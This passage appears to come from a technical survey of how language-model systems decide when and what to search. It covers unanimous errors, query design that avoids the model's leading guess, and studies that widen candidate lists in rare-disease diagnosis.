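All of this depends on search rarely turning right answers into wrong ones. If that happens to more than one in twelve of the unanimous right answers, searching for the unanimous group lowers accuracy. On TriviaQA, giving Qwen3-8B five passages from the Wikipedia index spoiled about 24% of its right answers and corrected only 32% of its wrong ones. Search may spoil fewer of the confident right answers, but a developer with a poor search engine might do better to check answers against the documents and pass any conflict to a person instead of replacing the answer.

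The 8 silent errors out of 20 are not an extreme assumption. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, Julka (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini documents and drew five samples per question. The samples were unanimous in 59% of errors with ordinary passage search and 42% with a knowledge graph, which is a network of entities and the relations between them. Because the model already had documents, this result applies to deciding whether to search again. At that stage, samples can also agree because they share a document. Drawing more samples helped only a little. On 2WikiMultiHopQA with passage search, 79% of errors were unanimous across five samples and 68% across twenty.

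A system can also decide whether to search without using the model's answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that search when the question concerns a little-known person or thing, since models know less about those. This rule could catch a unanimous error about an obscure record label, but not a popular misconception about Australia's capital.

Julka instead combined agreement with checks of whether the retrieved passages and the knowledge graph each supported the answer. When the system accepted only answers that passed all three checks, 91.9% of those were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. But it accepted only 7.7% of all answers, so the other 92.3% would still need another search or a person.

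### What the query can return

A search may still miss the right answer if the query assumes the wrong one. Suppose a patient has lupus, but the model has diagnosed Lyme disease. A query for "Lyme disease joint pain fatigue" will return pages that correctly list both symptoms under Lyme disease. The model is then likely to become more confident in its diagnosis, although those pages don't compare Lyme disease with lupus.

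The model doesn't have to think of lupus to write a query that could well return it. It can list the patient's findings, such as joint pain, a rash across the cheeks and protein in the urine, without naming a diagnosis. It can also search for diseases that doctors mistake for Lyme disease.

Many systems include the model's own text in the query. IRCoT, one of the eight systems that Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested, bases each new query on the last sentence of the reasoning trace. This helps when the sentence states a correct intermediate fact, which may be why IRCoT did well on questions that need several documents. But if the sentence names the wrong person, the next search is likely to be about that person.

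Leaving the model's answer out of the query doesn't guarantee a good search, though. One of Julka's questions was which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The right answer is Seti I, but the search matched the question to Ramesses II, whose temple is next to it. The model answered "Ramesses II" in all five samples, and the knowledge graph contained a plausible path to that answer. Only the check against the passages' text raised a warning.

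*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026) gives an agent explicit rules for choosing its queries. The agent searches again when its confidence is low or when it can't decide between related diseases. If no candidate explains the patient's most specific finding, it searches for that finding in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases. If the responsible gene might be a recent discovery, it searches the medical literature for several of the most specific findings together. If it has identified a family of diseases but not which disease in it the patient has, it compares the description of each one with the whole case.

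The rules also forbid high confidence when the most specific findings match no candidate diagnosis. An unexplained finding can therefore start a search even if the model would otherwise be sure of its diagnosis. A trigger based on disagreement could not do this. This rule won't help when the wrong disease explains every recorded finding.

The most specific findings matter because common ones hardly narrow the search. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) reports that a single finding can be associated with from one to more than 1,026 rare diseases. Searching for a finding shared by a thousand diseases will probably return the best-known ones, which the model has likely already considered.

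No published experiment in diagnosis seems to have given the same model the same patients and varied only whether the search query includes the model's leading diagnosis. The argument for leaving that diagnosis out is strong, but the size of the benefit is unknown. The closest evidence comes from studies that widen the list of candidate diseases in other ways.

### Getting the right disease onto the list

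Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025), in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, compared giving a model candidate diagnoses with having it propose its own. They generated cases of 575 rare diseases with an expert system, a program with medical rules written by specialists. Language models turned the cases into conversations between doctor and patient. The researchers trained a small Llama model to read a conversation and list up to five rare diseases. GPT-4o received this list and wrote the final five diagnoses.

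| Source of the extra candidates | Right disease in final five | Right disease ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o itself | 52.7% | 26.0% |
| Trained candidate model | 74.4% | 33.1% |

These results are for 3,403 conversations written by GPT-4o, and the results for conversations written by Claude showed the same pattern. Asking GPT-4o for more rare diseases made its answers slightly worse, presumably because it mostly added wrong candidates. The trained model helped a great deal, but mainly by getting the right disease onto the final list. The right disease ranked first only 4.5 percentage points more often.

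Schumacher and colleagues report a success rate of 88.8% for the candidate model on conversations written by GPT-4o. If that means the right disease was among its candidates, GPT-4o dropped it from the final five in at least 14% of conversations. Some caution about suggesting rare diseases may be reasonable, because most patients with these symptoms have a common one. But every test patient had a rare disease, so the experiment can't show how often the extra candidates would mislead a doctor whose patient has flu. The candidate model was also trained on conversations produced by the same process as the test, so its success rate is probably higher than it would be in a clinic.

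Ordinary retrieval also leaves out many right diagnoses. In *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026), a retrieval system listed 30 diseases for each of 1,122 rare-disease patients, and a language model reordered the list. Reordering raised the share of patients with the right disease in first place by 12.6 percentage points over the paper's baseline. But the list left out the right disease for 30% of patients, so reordering could not help them. Another retrieval tool, LIRICAL, found more than half of the missing diagnoses. Combining the two tools could therefore put the right disease on the list for more than 85% of patients, although the longer list would be harder to rank.

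Chen also hid some of each patient's findings to test whether the system could choose a useful question to ask next. Its suggestions asked for a hidden finding 0.6% of the time, compared with 1.2% for simple baselines. Perfect choices would have raised the share of patients whose top-ranked diagnosis was correct by 11 percentage points. Being uncertain about a diagnosis did not make the system good at deciding what to find out.

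*RareLens* (2026) widened the list of possible diseases by using other models instead of search. Together, the models proposed an average of 26.7 different diseases per case, and a system trained on their differing reasoning produced a short ranked list. At a first visit, the system's top five included the right disease in 79.6% of cases, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5 alone. It also ranked the right disease first in 15.3% of the cases that at least ten models had got wrong. With laboratory and imaging results, its top-five rate rose to 96.1%. That gain is larger than its advantage over GPT-5, so ordering the right test may often be more useful than searching for more candidates.

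### Working out which fact is missing

A system could also ask the model why it is unsure and use the reply to write a query. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions that models failed because a document was missing, the question was ambiguous or the reasoning was too hard. When a document was missing, GPT-4o recognised this in only 19% of cases and usually classified the question as ambiguous. In one illustration, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, the supplied document is about London, and the model asks whether the user meant London.

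In one proposed method, the model first writes a follow-up question about whatever confuses it. If that question has one factual answer, the system uses it as the search query. If several answers would fit, the system asks the user. If the question only repeats the original one, the model reasons for longer.

Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, use a model's sampled answers to identify what knowledge it lacks. They sample ten answers to a question. If the entropy is above a threshold, a second model reads the answers and classifies the cause of the uncertainty as an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. When knowledge is missing, the second model also names the missing fact or concept. A web search for it returns a short passage, and the first model answers again with that passage in its prompt.

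One question was about the sequence of energy transformations in a flashlight. Five samples began with electrical energy and five with chemical energy. According to the second model, some answers didn't account for the fact that a battery stores chemical energy. A query about how batteries work doesn't assume either answer, so the search isn't limited to finding support for one of them.

The table shows accuracy on the high-entropy physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, before and after supplying the passage.

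| Model | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28.3% → 34.8% | 30.8% → 35.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.4% → 43.5% | 41.7% → 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 29.6% → 72.2% | 37.0% → 74.1% |
| o1-mini | 50.0% → 70.8% | 52.2% → 56.5% |

All eight results improved, and GPT-4o's gains were very large, but the groups of questions were small. The percentages for o1-mini in chemistry are consistent with a rise from 12 to 13 right answers out of 23. Nan and colleagues also report no control in which the model received a passage found by searching with the original question, so it isn't clear how much naming the missing concept helped. The questions are also public, so a web search might have returned some of their answers. Of the 40 questions the researchers inspected by hand, the model still got 23 wrong after reading the passage, usually because of faulty logic or calculation.

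The method also searches only when the samples disagree enough. The threshold was 0.89, apparently in bits, since the five-to-five split in the flashlight example scores 1 bit but only 0.69 nats. A seven-to-three split scores 0.88 bits, just below the threshold. If all ten samples had begun with electrical energy, the system would not have looked up how a battery works.
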